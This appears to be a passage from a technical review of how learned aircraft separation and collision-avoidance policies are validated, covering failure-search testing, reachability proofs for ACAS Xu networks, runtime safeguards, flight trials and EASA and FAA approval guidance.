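Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) did not reproduce this advantage in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They found serious errors in parts of the original code and rewrote the tool from its published description. In tests on seven tasks, the version without the freshness measure always found at least as many failures as the version with it. On the ACAS Xu networks, it found 175% more from the same number of tests. Calculating freshness also more than doubled the running time for most tasks.

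Both versions beat purely random testing on six of the seven tasks, so the search was useful even though the coverage measure was not. But on the ACAS Xu networks, each of the three methods, including random testing, seemed to find failures that the other two did not, judging by a two-dimensional plot of the results, so a tester who used only the method with the highest count would probably have missed some.

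*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzz testing tools and random testing on two control problems and a driving simulator. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, while SeqDivFuzz, which stops runs early if they resemble previous ones, found a wider variety. Random testing was often competitive on the simpler problems. The study tested MDPFuzz only as a whole, so it does not show whether the freshness measure contributes anything.

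Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. This removes impossible tests, but also discards some that a better policy could have passed. The same check would suit aircraft separation, where no change of speed could have prevented some losses of separation.

### When a search finds nothing

The 3/n rule does not apply to a search for failures, because it requires independent tests drawn from realistic traffic. In a search, each attempt depends on the previous ones and the traffic is deliberately unrealistic. An adversary's 2,000 attempts without a failure therefore do not establish that the failure rate is below 0.15%, since the attempts may all have covered similar, harmless scenarios. Lee and colleagues note in their work on AST that searches for failures can handle much larger systems than proofs can but generally cannot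 show that no failures exist.

The truck study shows that a poorly tuned search can find few failures even when a better-tuned one finds many. Before the main tests, Warner and colleagues trained the adversary against the same planner with several values of each of its settings, for 300 episodes each time. The learning rate, which controls how far the adversary's network changes after each batch of experience, made a large difference. At a rate of 0.0003, 96% of episodes ended in a collision, compared with only 3% at 0.001 or 0.00005. A team that had tried only one of the poor values might have concluded that the truck was close to safe in this manoeuvre.

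A search that finds no faults is more informative if the testers know how often it detects faults that exist. They could estimate this by planting faults, for instance by training a separation policy to ignore traffic from one route, and checking how often the search exposes them. Suppose they think the real system is as likely as not to have a serious fault. If the search finds 90% of planted faults, finding none in the real system lowers that probability from 50% to 9%. If it finds only 30%, the probability is still 41%. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so both probabilities may be too low.

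### The same failure again and again

A search can also find many failures but reveal little about the system, because an AST adversary that has found one reliable failure usually loses reward by trying anything else. The adversary caused more than 280 collisions in its 300 runs against the truck, but when Warner and colleagues analysed 300 such failures, they found only three groups of position errors. The adversary also caused a collision in every run when they moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away. That indicates a robust weakness in the planner, but 200 more examples of it should not be counted as separate findings.

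The network in the middle row of the truck table is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Like the cross-entropy method, it starts from random runs, keeps the most dangerous 30%, retrains on them and repeats. Unlike a single bell curve, it can represent several separate groups of failures, so it samples a wider range. The failures it found were more varied than AST's and much more likely to occur, but finding each collision took over 20 times as much computing.

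*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the same trade-off, in which a sampler that covers more kinds of failure has to sample errors that are less certain to cause one. Even a flexible sampler can end up covering only some kinds of failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a car met intruders coming from different directions at an intersection. Failures were far more frequent with intruders from the north, so those failures soon dominated the training data, and the model missed failures from the other directions.

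Aircraft tests could run into the same problem. If most losses of separation happen because an aircraft brakes in front of others, a single search over all non-cooperative behaviour will mostly find those cases. Searching separately for each kind of behaviour and each route takes more simulation, but it keeps the most common failure from dominating the results.

### Testing again after retraining

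The failures can be used to train the system further. Pang and colleagues did this with the ACAS Xu networks, using the dangerous moments, labelled with the correct action, together with ordinary flights. A new 12-hour search then found 29 collisions, compared with 139 before. The average reward stayed the same on 3,000 random starting positions that had not previously led to a crash.

A replay of only the old failures would have been a weak test, because the networks had just been trained on them and might have passed them all. The new search shows that the repair carried over to many similar situations and that some failures remained. The unchanged average reward is weaker evidence, since one new collision in 3,000 flights would barely change it.

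Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so a policy can become worse in situations unrelated to the repair, and failure-free tests of the old version no longer put a limit on the failure rate of the new one. Kang and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 random starting conditions to measure how the repaired policies performed in general and how many new faults the repair had introduced.

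Such a set becomes less reliable as evidence if developers use it repeatedly. A policy that fails in 0.3% of runs has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If developers retrain it 20 times without really improving it, and check each version on 1,000 tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will pass by luck. Reusing the same 1,000 tests also gradually adapts the developers' choices to those tests. The 3/n rule holds only for new random tests that the developers run once, on the version they intend to put into service.

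## Mathematical proofs about learned policies and safeguards in flight

A simulated test covers one starting position and one sequence of events, while a proof can cover every starting position in a region and every sequence of events that a model of the aircraft allows, including ones no tester would think of. But the proof applies only to behavior the model allows. If the model limits intruders to turns of 1 degree per second, the proof does not cover an intruder that turns at 3 degrees per second.

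Much of this work concerns ACAS Xu, which picks turn advisories for unmanned aircraft from a huge table of scores. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that even a heavily reduced table needs more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. These networks are much easier to check than a learned separation policy because they are small, handle one intruder at a time, and can be compared with a table of right answers.

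### Reachability analysis for one pair of aircraft

The first proofs covered single decisions. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, for example that an intruder approaching from directly ahead always triggers a turn. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties sanity checks in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. A network can satisfy all of them and still steer an aircraft into a collision over the next minute, so a proof of safety must also account for how the aircraft move.

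Reachability analysis does this. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable states over a period as all the states the system can be in at some moment of that period, from any allowed start. The system is safe if none of them is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The exact set is usually too hard to calculate, so the analysis builds a larger one that certainly contains it:

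1. Divide the possible states into small cells, each covering a range of distances, bearings and headings.
2. For each cell, bound the network's outputs to find out which advisories it could give there.
3. For each of those advisories, move both aircraft forward by one second, allowing every turn rate within the model's limits, and mark every cell they could reach.
4. Stop if a marked cell touches the NMAC zone. Otherwise repeat from the marked cells until no new ones appear.

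The second step is the hard one, as a toy network illustrates. Its only input, x, is the distance in thousands of feet. It has two neurons, max(0, 2x − 5) and max(0, 7 − 2x), and their sum is the score for turning. Doing nothing always scores 1.7, and the higher score wins. For x between 3.0 and 3.2, the first neuron lies between 1.0 and 1.4 and the second between 0.6 and 1.0, so adding their bounds puts the sum between 1.6 and 2.4. Because 1.6 is below 1.7, the analysis can't rule out doing nothing and has to follow both possibilities. The sum is actually 2 throughout this range, because one neuron rises as fast as the other falls. Cutting the cell in half narrows the bounds to 1.8 and 2.2 in each half, which rules out doing nothing.

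Errors also build up in the third step. In Julian and Kochenderfer's model, the intruder flies at 185 feet per second and can turn by up to 1 degree per second. It could be about 160 feet to either side of its original line after 10 seconds, 640 feet after 20 seconds, and 1,420 feet after 30 seconds.

If the enlarged set never touches the NMAC zone, the real system cannot reach that zone. An overlap may mean that the real system can reach the zone, or only that the bounds were too loose.

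### What the proofs found

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, and proved both safe within set limits on how the aircraft move. With wider limits, collisions became possible, but the researchers could restore the guarantee by adjusting the networks' scores in flight or by making the system alert more readily.

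Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyse the 45 larger networks of an early ACAS Xu prototype by working backwards from near mid-air collisions (NMACs). They round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. This makes the number of possible inputs finite, so they can run the network on each one instead of bounding its outputs. They divide all possible NMACs into about 1.27 million cells. For each cell, they calculate where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, keep only the positions where the network would have given the advisory that leads there, and repeat. If no earlier positions remain, that NMAC cannot be reached. If the earlier positions extend beyond 10 nautical miles, where the system is not yet active, they replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

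The search assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory at once. These assumptions favoured the system, but the search still usually found a real NMAC within a minute. In one case, the equipped aircraft is already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the network turns it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the NMAC, just as the intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction.

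| Networks | Speed of equipped aircraft | Speed of intruder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, turn advisories | 200 ft/s | 185 ft/s | safe within set limits on motion |
| Bak and Tran, full range | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | unsafe |
| Bak and Tran, fixed speeds | 200 ft/s | 185 ft/s | safe with rounded inputs |
| Bak and Tran, fast aircraft only | 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | safe with rounded inputs |

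The last row is a proof, but its speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners cruise. Bak and Tran found an NMAC with the original networks at 964 feet per second. They also check for NMACs only once a second, and two aircraft closing head-on at 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide zone in less than half a second. They note that standard methods could also check the moments in between.

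Their comparison shows that random simulation can miss NMACs that the backward search finds. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one simulated encounter in 88,000 ended in an NMAC. In 150 million of these simulations, no NMAC involved an equipped aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. A tester who concluded from the simulations that speeds of 500 feet per second or more were safe would have been wrong.

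Christensen and colleagues instead try to guarantee that the compressed system gives the same advisories as the table. They run the network at every grid point of the table and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks these corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Their best networks were right at 97% or more of the points, and with the corrections the system matches the table at all of them. It needs almost 1,000 times less memory than the table for turns, and over 10 times less for climbs and descents.

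That guarantee covers simplified systems, and only at the grid points, so positions in between need separate treatment. It also doesn't show whether the table is safe, and a perfect copy would reproduce any NMACs the table leads to. The method doesn't apply directly to separation policies trained by trial and error, because they have no table of right answers.

### Many aircraft, each with a network

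Julian and Kochenderfer's grid for turn advisories has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, or about 54,000 combinations. A second intruder raises that to 2.9 billion, and five intruders to about 4.5 × 10²³.

When every aircraft runs a network, the analysis must also bound all the networks together. If the bounds leave three possible speed changes for each of 30 aircraft, the analysis must follow about 200 trillion combinations in a single step. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes formal verification as impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Bak and Tran's method avoids that limit because it only has to run the network, but the network must have few inputs.

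Checking each pair of aircraft separately would take less computation, but proving that each pair is safe doesn't prove that the traffic as a whole is safe. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* explains, ACAS X scores every advisory against each intruder, takes the worst score for each advisory, and picks the advisory whose worst score is highest. With one intruder on the left and another equally far away on the right, both turns score badly, and the system advises no manoeuvre. A proof that the aircraft avoids the left-hand intruder may depend on a right turn that the aircraft doesn't make when both intruders are present.

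### An intruder that can do anything

One way to simplify the problem is to ignore the neighbours' networks and let each neighbour do anything it is physically capable of. This would also cover non-cooperative aircraft, but the statement to be proved may then be false for every policy. An intruder that flies at 400 feet per second, always straight at an aircraft travelling at 200 feet per second, closes the gap by at least 200 feet every second, whichever way the other aircraft turns. It arrives from 10 nautical miles away within about five minutes. Bak and Tran acknowledge that ACAS Xu can be unsafe against a faster, adversarial intruder.

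If a proof attempt fails for every policy, it can't be used to tell good policies from bad ones. A guarantee that accounts for every possible fault can also be too weak to use, as with the limit Zongo and colleagues proved for corrupted position data.

Limiting the intruder's turns and accelerations makes a proof possible, but someone then has to justify those limits for a pilot who isn't paying attention. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that even within reasonable limits, one very unlikely pattern of accelerations is enough for worst-case analysis to classify a system as unsafe. In the model that Julian and Kochenderfer used to build their tables, an intruder has a 25% chance of its strongest upward acceleration in any given second. The chance of 20 such seconds in a row is about one in a trillion, yet the analysis gives this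 path the same weight as level flight. Weighting paths by their probability solves that problem, but the result then depends on an encounter model again.

A more useful property might cover only states from which some manoeuvre still guarantees separation, and require the policy to stay within those states. Some in-flight safeguards work on this principle.

### Letting the network vote

The simplest safeguard to add is the module that Guo, Brittain and Wei describe in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*. It needs no retraining and repeats each decision with small changes:

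- It makes five copies of the input and adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- It runs the network five times on each copy, each time switching off a random 20% of the units in two of its layers. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.
- It draws one action for each copy from that copy's five results, and the aircraft takes the action with the most votes.

The network is sensitive to errors in the data if its answers vary widely when the input changes slightly. If the answers vary when some of the network's units are left out, its training probably did not prepare it well for the situation.

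Guo, Brittain and Wei trained D2MAV-A on one simple layout and tested it on three others, with 50 runs each.

| Layout | No module | Noise only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

*Average number of aircraft that left the sector without a loss of separation, apparently out of 30.*

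Every version of the module helped. In denser traffic, the combined version raised the score in layout C from 18.80 to 29.20. But it never did better than the better of its two parts alone, and in layout D it did worse than both. About five aircraft per run still lost separation there.

Voting can remove scattered errors but makes consistent ones more frequent. With two possible actions and independent votes, a majority of five is right 84% of the time if each vote is right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. If a network has learned that the other aircraft always gives way, most of its votes may repeat that mistake when the other aircraft doesn't. The tests varied the routes and traffic density but included no non-cooperative aircraft.

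The module also makes little use of the uncertainty it measures. A three-to-two vote leads to the same action as a unanimous one, although a split vote would be a good reason to alert a controller or switch to a more cautious rule.

### A monitor with a backup controller

In their FAA-funded position paper, *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) propose such a switch. Their framework combines three kinds of protection. Before deployment, it searches for failures in a fast, crude simulator, and uses a slower, more realistic one where the added realism justifies the extra time. In flight, the voting module handles uncertainty, and a separate monitor checks where the aircraft could go next.

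The monitor uses reachability analysis, mostly computed in advance and stored in tables. These list how far the aircraft could move in the next 5 to 20 seconds for each range of speeds and accelerations. A drone flying at 10 metres per second, with acceleration or braking of up to 2 metres per second squared, will be between 25 and 75 metres further on after 5 seconds, and between 0 and 200 metres after 10. The monitor adds these distances to the current position and compares the result with formal rules, such as "stay inside the boundary". If the drone could break a rule, the monitor raises an alert or hands over to a backup controller.

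Baheri and colleagues argue that this guarantees safety if the monitor detects every violation in time and the backup controller verifiably avoids it. Those two conditions are the hardest to establish in traffic. The paper covers fixed obstacles, boundaries and intruders that the operator controls, and leaves intruders that are neither controllable nor predictable to future research. The time scale is also short for separation assurance, since an aircraft at 250 knots flies 1.4 nautical miles in 20 seconds, less than half of a 3-mile minimum. The paper describes a planned flight test with a real eight-rotor drone and simulated intruders but reports no results.

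### Control barrier functions on an F-16

A related safeguard has flown on a full-sized aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The system uses a *control barrier function*, a function whose value is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must never let this value fall below zero.

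Being inside the limits at the moment isn't enough. An aircraft diving steeply just above its minimum altitude is still inside them but may be unable to pull out in time. The system therefore keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The barrier function m is the smallest safety margin along that predicted path, including a check that the turn ends in a state the aircraft can safely maintain. The command sent to the aircraft is

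(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βm)

where β sets how close to the limit the system begins to act. If β is 0.01 per foot, the backup has a weight of 0.7% at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at zero. Within the model, Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts in the safe region stays there.

Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, separately and in combination. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and did not cross the boundary in the position tests. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

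The flights show that such a filter can run on a real aircraft and withstand hostile commands, but they are weak evidence about how often it would fail. Even if the 14 test points had been random samples, passing all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of 19%. The commands came from a human pilot rather than a learned policy, and no test involved avoiding another aircraft, which Singletary and colleagues list as future work. That task differs from staying within a fixed boundary because the safe region around an intruder depends on what the intruder does next.

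### Validating the safeguard

Any safeguard is additional software that can fail, so it needs its own validation. The usual argument for safeguards is that they can be much simpler than the policy they protect. The F-16 system predicts one turn with a model of eight variables, and its proof does not depend on why the pilot gave a command. A network could therefore replace the pilot, and engineers could retrain it without redoing the proof, provided its commands met the same mathematical conditions. The voting module is no simpler than the network it is meant to protect, because it consists of 25 runs of that network.

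For separation, a simple safeguard also needs a backup manoeuvre that works in traffic. A level turn may take an aircraft into the path of a third aircraft. Drones that can hover have the easier option of stopping. A whole queue of them can stop safely if each drone leaves enough room to stop behind the one ahead, even when that one brakes as hard as it can. This argument holds for any number of drones and does not depend on how their neural networks work, but it does not cover a light aircraft that crosses the route, because stopping may leave a drone in its path.

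A filter that uses the same position data as the policy doesn't help with aircraft that don't broadcast or with false positions. Independent sensors would help, but they would also need validation.

Even a correct safeguard changes the traffic when it overrides the policy. The aircraft may end up in a state that was rare in the policy's training, and nearby aircraft have to react to a manoeuvre that no policy produced. Testers therefore need to run the policy and the safeguard together in dense traffic, and count the losses of separation that the interventions cause as well as the ones they prevent.

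## Trials, operational experience and the approval of learned systems

The FAA accepted ACAS X based on simulation, flights by test crews against real aircraft, and months of use by airline pilots. A standards committee reviewed the results along the way. Almost all the published evidence on learned separation comes from the first stage, simulation.

### How ACAS X reached the cockpit

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes 15 months of tuning, in which the developers simulated ACAS X, changed its logic by hand or with an optimiser, and simulated it again. For ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS on airliners, the team then ran two major flight tests with a total of 279 scripted encounters. They chose only encounters in which the aircraft could stay safely apart throughout.

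The team used data from these flights to correct and validate its simulation tools. The flights also showed how pilots reacted to the alerts and exposed several performance problems. But the team could not measure a failure rate from them. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample, passing all of them would only show that the rate was below about 1%, and simulation had already given a far lower NMAC rate.

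Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months across the United States in an unscripted operational evaluation. It showed that the warnings about nearby traffic needed changes and that the tracking software needed adjustment. A similar programme for TCAS had found several surveillance problems. Simulation and scripted flights had not revealed these faults.

RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly published the resulting standard. It contains the decision logic, written as computer code, along with the required performance and the tests. Manufacturers build to it, and regulators approve each installation and set the procedures for pilots and controllers. A pilot must follow an advisory even if a controller has said something else. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed the controller's instructions, which conflicted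 with their TCAS advisory. Software that gives separation advice adds a third source of guidance, so it needs an equally clear order of priority.

Monitoring continues after a system enters service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, it also broadcasts a report of the advisory and the intruder. Regulators and researchers collect these reports, and those from TCAS helped the ACAS X developers reduce unwanted alerts.

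### Which steps carry over to a neural network

| Step | ACAS X | Learned separation software |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | mostly pairs of aircraft | whole sectors, with other operators' software in them |
| Scripted flights | a few aircraft at a time | many aircraft, most of which would have to be virtual |
| Operational evaluation | airline pilots follow the advisories | the software can first run alongside controllers without sending advice |
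| Standard | one published logic for every manufacturer | one published network, or shared rules for private ones |
| Monitoring | each advisory triggers a report | speed advice is routine, so reports need a different trigger |

A published standard would help with the problem of private conventions, in which two networks trained separately each act as though the other will give way. In ACAS X and TCAS, the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its manoeuvre first, then signals to the other which direction to avoid. A standard for learned separation could impose a similar rule, or require every company to fly the same network. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* predicts that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes that consider the wider system around the network.

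Running the software alongside controllers is the easiest of these steps to start. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the latest guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reports that the guidance allows such "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. The software receives live position data, with its gaps and delays, and engineers compare its advice with what the controllers did.

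In shadow operation, however, the aircraft follow the controllers' instructions, not the software's. If the software advises an aircraft at 250 knots to slow to 230 and the controller leaves it at 250, three minutes later the aircraft is a nautical mile ahead of where the software's advice would have put it. The software then bases its next advice on the aircraft's actual position. Shadow operation can therefore test single decisions on real data, but it cannot reveal a loss of separation that builds up from the software's own manoeuvres, as could happen when each aircraft in a queue slows for the one in front.

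### A drone demonstration with live and virtual traffic

AMU-LED, a European demonstration project for drones and air taxis in cities, included a learned system. *Application of an autonomous multi-agent system using Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the software, a multi-agent policy trained with the same algorithm as many of the airliner systems. It resolves conflicts during low-altitude cruise and is meant for the companies that will provide traffic services to drones in Europe.

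The demonstration combined live and virtual traffic, with flight plans designed to cross and produce frequent conflicts. It progressed in steps to more complex scenarios and compared two ways for the agents to observe other traffic. The paper describes the results as "encouraging".

Mixing live and virtual aircraft is probably the only safe way to fly a crowded test. A real drone has real navigation errors, radio delays and braking, and nobody is hurt if it collides with a virtual aircraft. But the virtual aircraft behave as the programmers expected, so these tests provide little evidence of how people or other companies' software would react. And because the planners arranged the conflicts, even a precise count of failures would not show how often failures occur in ordinary traffic. The other flight evidence, from the F-16 with a safety filter, involved no second aircraft.

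### Human controllers and a digital partner

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested automation with human controllers in real-time simulation. European en route sectors normally have two controllers, one who talks to the pilots and one who coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, asked whether one controller with six support tools could do the work of both. In autumn 2023 they compared the two arrangements at two traffic levels. The same controllers worked in every condition so that differences in skill would not distort the comparison.

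At 80% of the sector's maximum declared capacity, the researchers found no harm to safety, workload or efficiency, and they estimate a 40% gain in cost efficiency. They limit this finding to normal conditions. They designed the concept for airspace above about 24,500 feet, which excludes aircraft flying under visual flight rules, and therefore most of the gliders and light aircraft that might go undetected.

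A finding of no harm is also weak evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose a pair of controllers loses separation once in 1,000 hours, and a controller working alone does so twice as often. If each arrangement ran for 40 hours, there would be an 89% chance of no loss in either, and the doubled risk would go unnoticed. (These figures are invented.)

Hunger and colleagues used a comparison anyway because a test against an absolute safety threshold needs a mathematical model with large uncertainties. A comparison needs only a reference that people already accept as safe, though its result is merely qualitative. A comparison would suit learned separation too, since a human team and the software could handle the same simulated traffic. The traffic would have to include aircraft that ignore instructions, or the comparison would again cover only normal conditions.

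DLR has since developed a digital controller called DIRC, which carries out some tasks itself and agrees with the human controller on who does what. According to DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, DIRC and European controllers working together safely handled up to 125% of declared sector capacity. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* says these were simulations, but does not give the number of controllers, runs or losses of separation. It describes declared capacity as the maximum workload defined for a sector, so the 125% mainly shows that DIRC relieved the controllers of work.

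It is also unclear whether DIRC learned to separate aircraft. DLR planned to build the prototype with artificial intelligence and machine learning, but the finished software may differ from the plan. Hand-written rules or a search through possible routes could produce the same instructions, and many engineers would call either one AI. Until DLR makes clear which parts learned from data, the DIRC trials are evidence about teamwork between controllers and automation and should not count as a test of a learned policy.

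### How far to trust the simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a policy in a simulator, and testers often evaluate the policy in the same one. If the simulated aircraft slow down faster than real ones, the policy can learn to start slowing down too late and still pass every test in that simulator.

Small errors also matter more for separation than for collision avoidance, because they have longer to grow. If the simulator's wind is wrong and an aircraft flies 10 knots faster over the ground than predicted, it is 0.08 nautical miles from its predicted position after 30 seconds and 1.7 after ten minutes, which is more than half of a 3-mile minimum. The policy receives new positions every few seconds and can correct for part of the error, but only if it left enough room.

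Testers could use scripted flights like those for ACAS X to check the simulator. They would simulate each encounter beforehand, write down the range that should contain the miss distance 95% of the time, and then fly the encounter. In 40 flights, about two results should fall outside their range. If ten do, the simulator is less accurate than its users believe, and any failure rate computed with it deserves less confidence.

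Flights of this kind can check how aircraft respond and how well the position data arrives. They are a poor check on how the simulation represents people, because a test pilot following a script does not behave like a distracted pilot. In the ACAS X stress tests, every simulated pilot obeyed an advisory after three or five seconds. Matching records of real advisories with the flight paths that followed could show how often real pilots do the same, but learned separation software has no such records yet.

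EASA (2026) writes that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". In reinforcement learning, the simulator produces that data, so a company seeking approval would have to defend its simulator as carefully as other developers defend their training data.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for now

None of the current documents gives a company a finished route to approval for a separation policy trained by reinforcement learning.

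| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | published in March 2024 | machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | published in June 2026, comments closed on 12 August | adds reinforcement learning and operation with little or no human involvement |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | published for comment in November 2025 | detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the EU's AI Act |
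| SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | draft | how to develop and assure aeronautical systems that use machine learning |
| FAA roadmap | first version published in 2024 | principles for assuring the safety of AI |

The concept papers, which are guidance rather than law, classify systems by how much authority the software has. A tool that suggests a speed for the controller to approve would be Level 1, and one that sends the speed itself under a controller's supervision would be Level 2. A fleet of delivery drones with a network on each aircraft would be Level 3, where the system acts with limited or no human involvement. EASA's guidance first covered both Level 3 and reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), so only draft guidance covers the designs that most need it.

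In its September 2026 paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA lists questions for them to ask applicants. Several apply directly to non-cooperative traffic: what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones, and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. An applicant could not answer any of these with a test report on 30 aircraft that all run the same policy.

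The rule proposal is a generic framework. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation.

SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on their joint standard since 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to find out why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. As mefby explains, traditional assurance traces each line of code back to a requirement, and nobody can do that with a neural network's weights.

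When SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented the standard to the FAA in August 2025, they were aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The page also gives a target of 30 June 2027 for a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps that the standard leaves there. A company that trains a separation policy today may therefore wait longer for a usable standard than one whose network recognises runways in camera images.

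The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes between systems that finish learning before approval and systems that continue to learn in service. The separation policies in the published tests are of the first kind, which is easier to approve because testers examine the same version that flies.

### Covering the operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as traffic density, speeds and equipment. EASA wants test data to cover the whole domain with the necessary "completeness and representativeness". Applicants largely decide how to demonstrate this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify tools or processes.

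Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for measuring test coverage. The tester first merges related conditions where possible and removes combinations that are impossible or harmless, then divides each remaining condition into intervals, with narrower intervals where safety depends more on that condition. Coverage is the fraction of remaining combinations with at least one test, and it must equal 1. If it is lower, the tester gets a list of the untested combinations to test next.

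They applied it to VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises on climbs and descents. Their grid divides relative altitude into 100 intervals, each aircraft's vertical rate into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes about 6.1 million combinations without counting the previous advisory. Their database of 1.97 million recorded states could fill at most a third of these.

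Simple physics rules out many of the test combinations. Neither aircraft climbs or descends faster than 3,200 feet per minute, so in five seconds they can close at most 533 feet vertically. Two aircraft that are 1,000 feet apart in altitude five seconds before they pass will still be at least 467 feet apart, so that case needs no test. Stefani and colleagues report that such rules cut the number of combinations by roughly 60% without losing any that matter for safety.

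A 60% cut would not be enough for a separation policy, because it would still leave 400 billion of the trillion combinations for an aircraft and its five nearest neighbours. The procedure also cannot yet handle conditions that are categories with no natural order. The software a neighbouring aircraft runs is one such condition, and it made a large difference in the Frisco simulations.

Stefani and colleagues state that full coverage would not prove the system safe, but they present it as a precondition for approval. Requiring it helps with non-cooperative traffic because an applicant who lists "aircraft that do not broadcast" as a condition must either test with them or exclude them from the domain, and excluding them only works if someone can keep them out of the airspace.

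### A dispute over an FAA planning tool

The validation of the FAA's SMART tool has been contentious even though the software does not separate aircraft. SMART uses about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths and traffic flow to predict congestion and suggest better routes before departure. The FAA began limited use around Washington on 21 September 2026. Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a talk with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of one sceptical congressman's worries.

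The FAA expanded SMART nationwide on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation, according to a letter from 24 House Democrats that MeriTalk describes. The lawmakers asked what performance data justified the expansion. At a hearing on 1 December, Bedford said that airlines and others had wanted to try the tool on more routes, that it runs separately from controllers' systems, and that controllers keep authority over separation. He did not name any benchmarks when asked which ones would show that the tool was ready to expand.

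SMART's failures would mostly waste time and fuel, so expanding it early is less risky than it would be for separation software. But a validation period can justify an expansion only if someone has decided beforehand which results count as a pass. For a learned separation policy, those results would have to include how it handles unresponsive aircraft, and 90 days of ordinary traffic might not include any.

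### What recorded traffic could add

Estimating a failure rate in service from the published test results would require, among other things, measuring how often aircraft fly without broadcasting their position.

Aircraft that do not transmit ADS-B are a risk to airliners as well as drones. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, the first mid-air collision of a passenger jet anywhere in nine years. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that TCAS worked as intended. TCAS does not depend on ADS-B because it can also interrogate another aircraft's transponder directly. A learned policy that received only ADS-B would not have detected the helicopter. Light aircraft, the kind that low-flying drones are most likely to meet, have about one mid-air collision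 per 4 million flight hours in the United States, 160 times the rate for jets.

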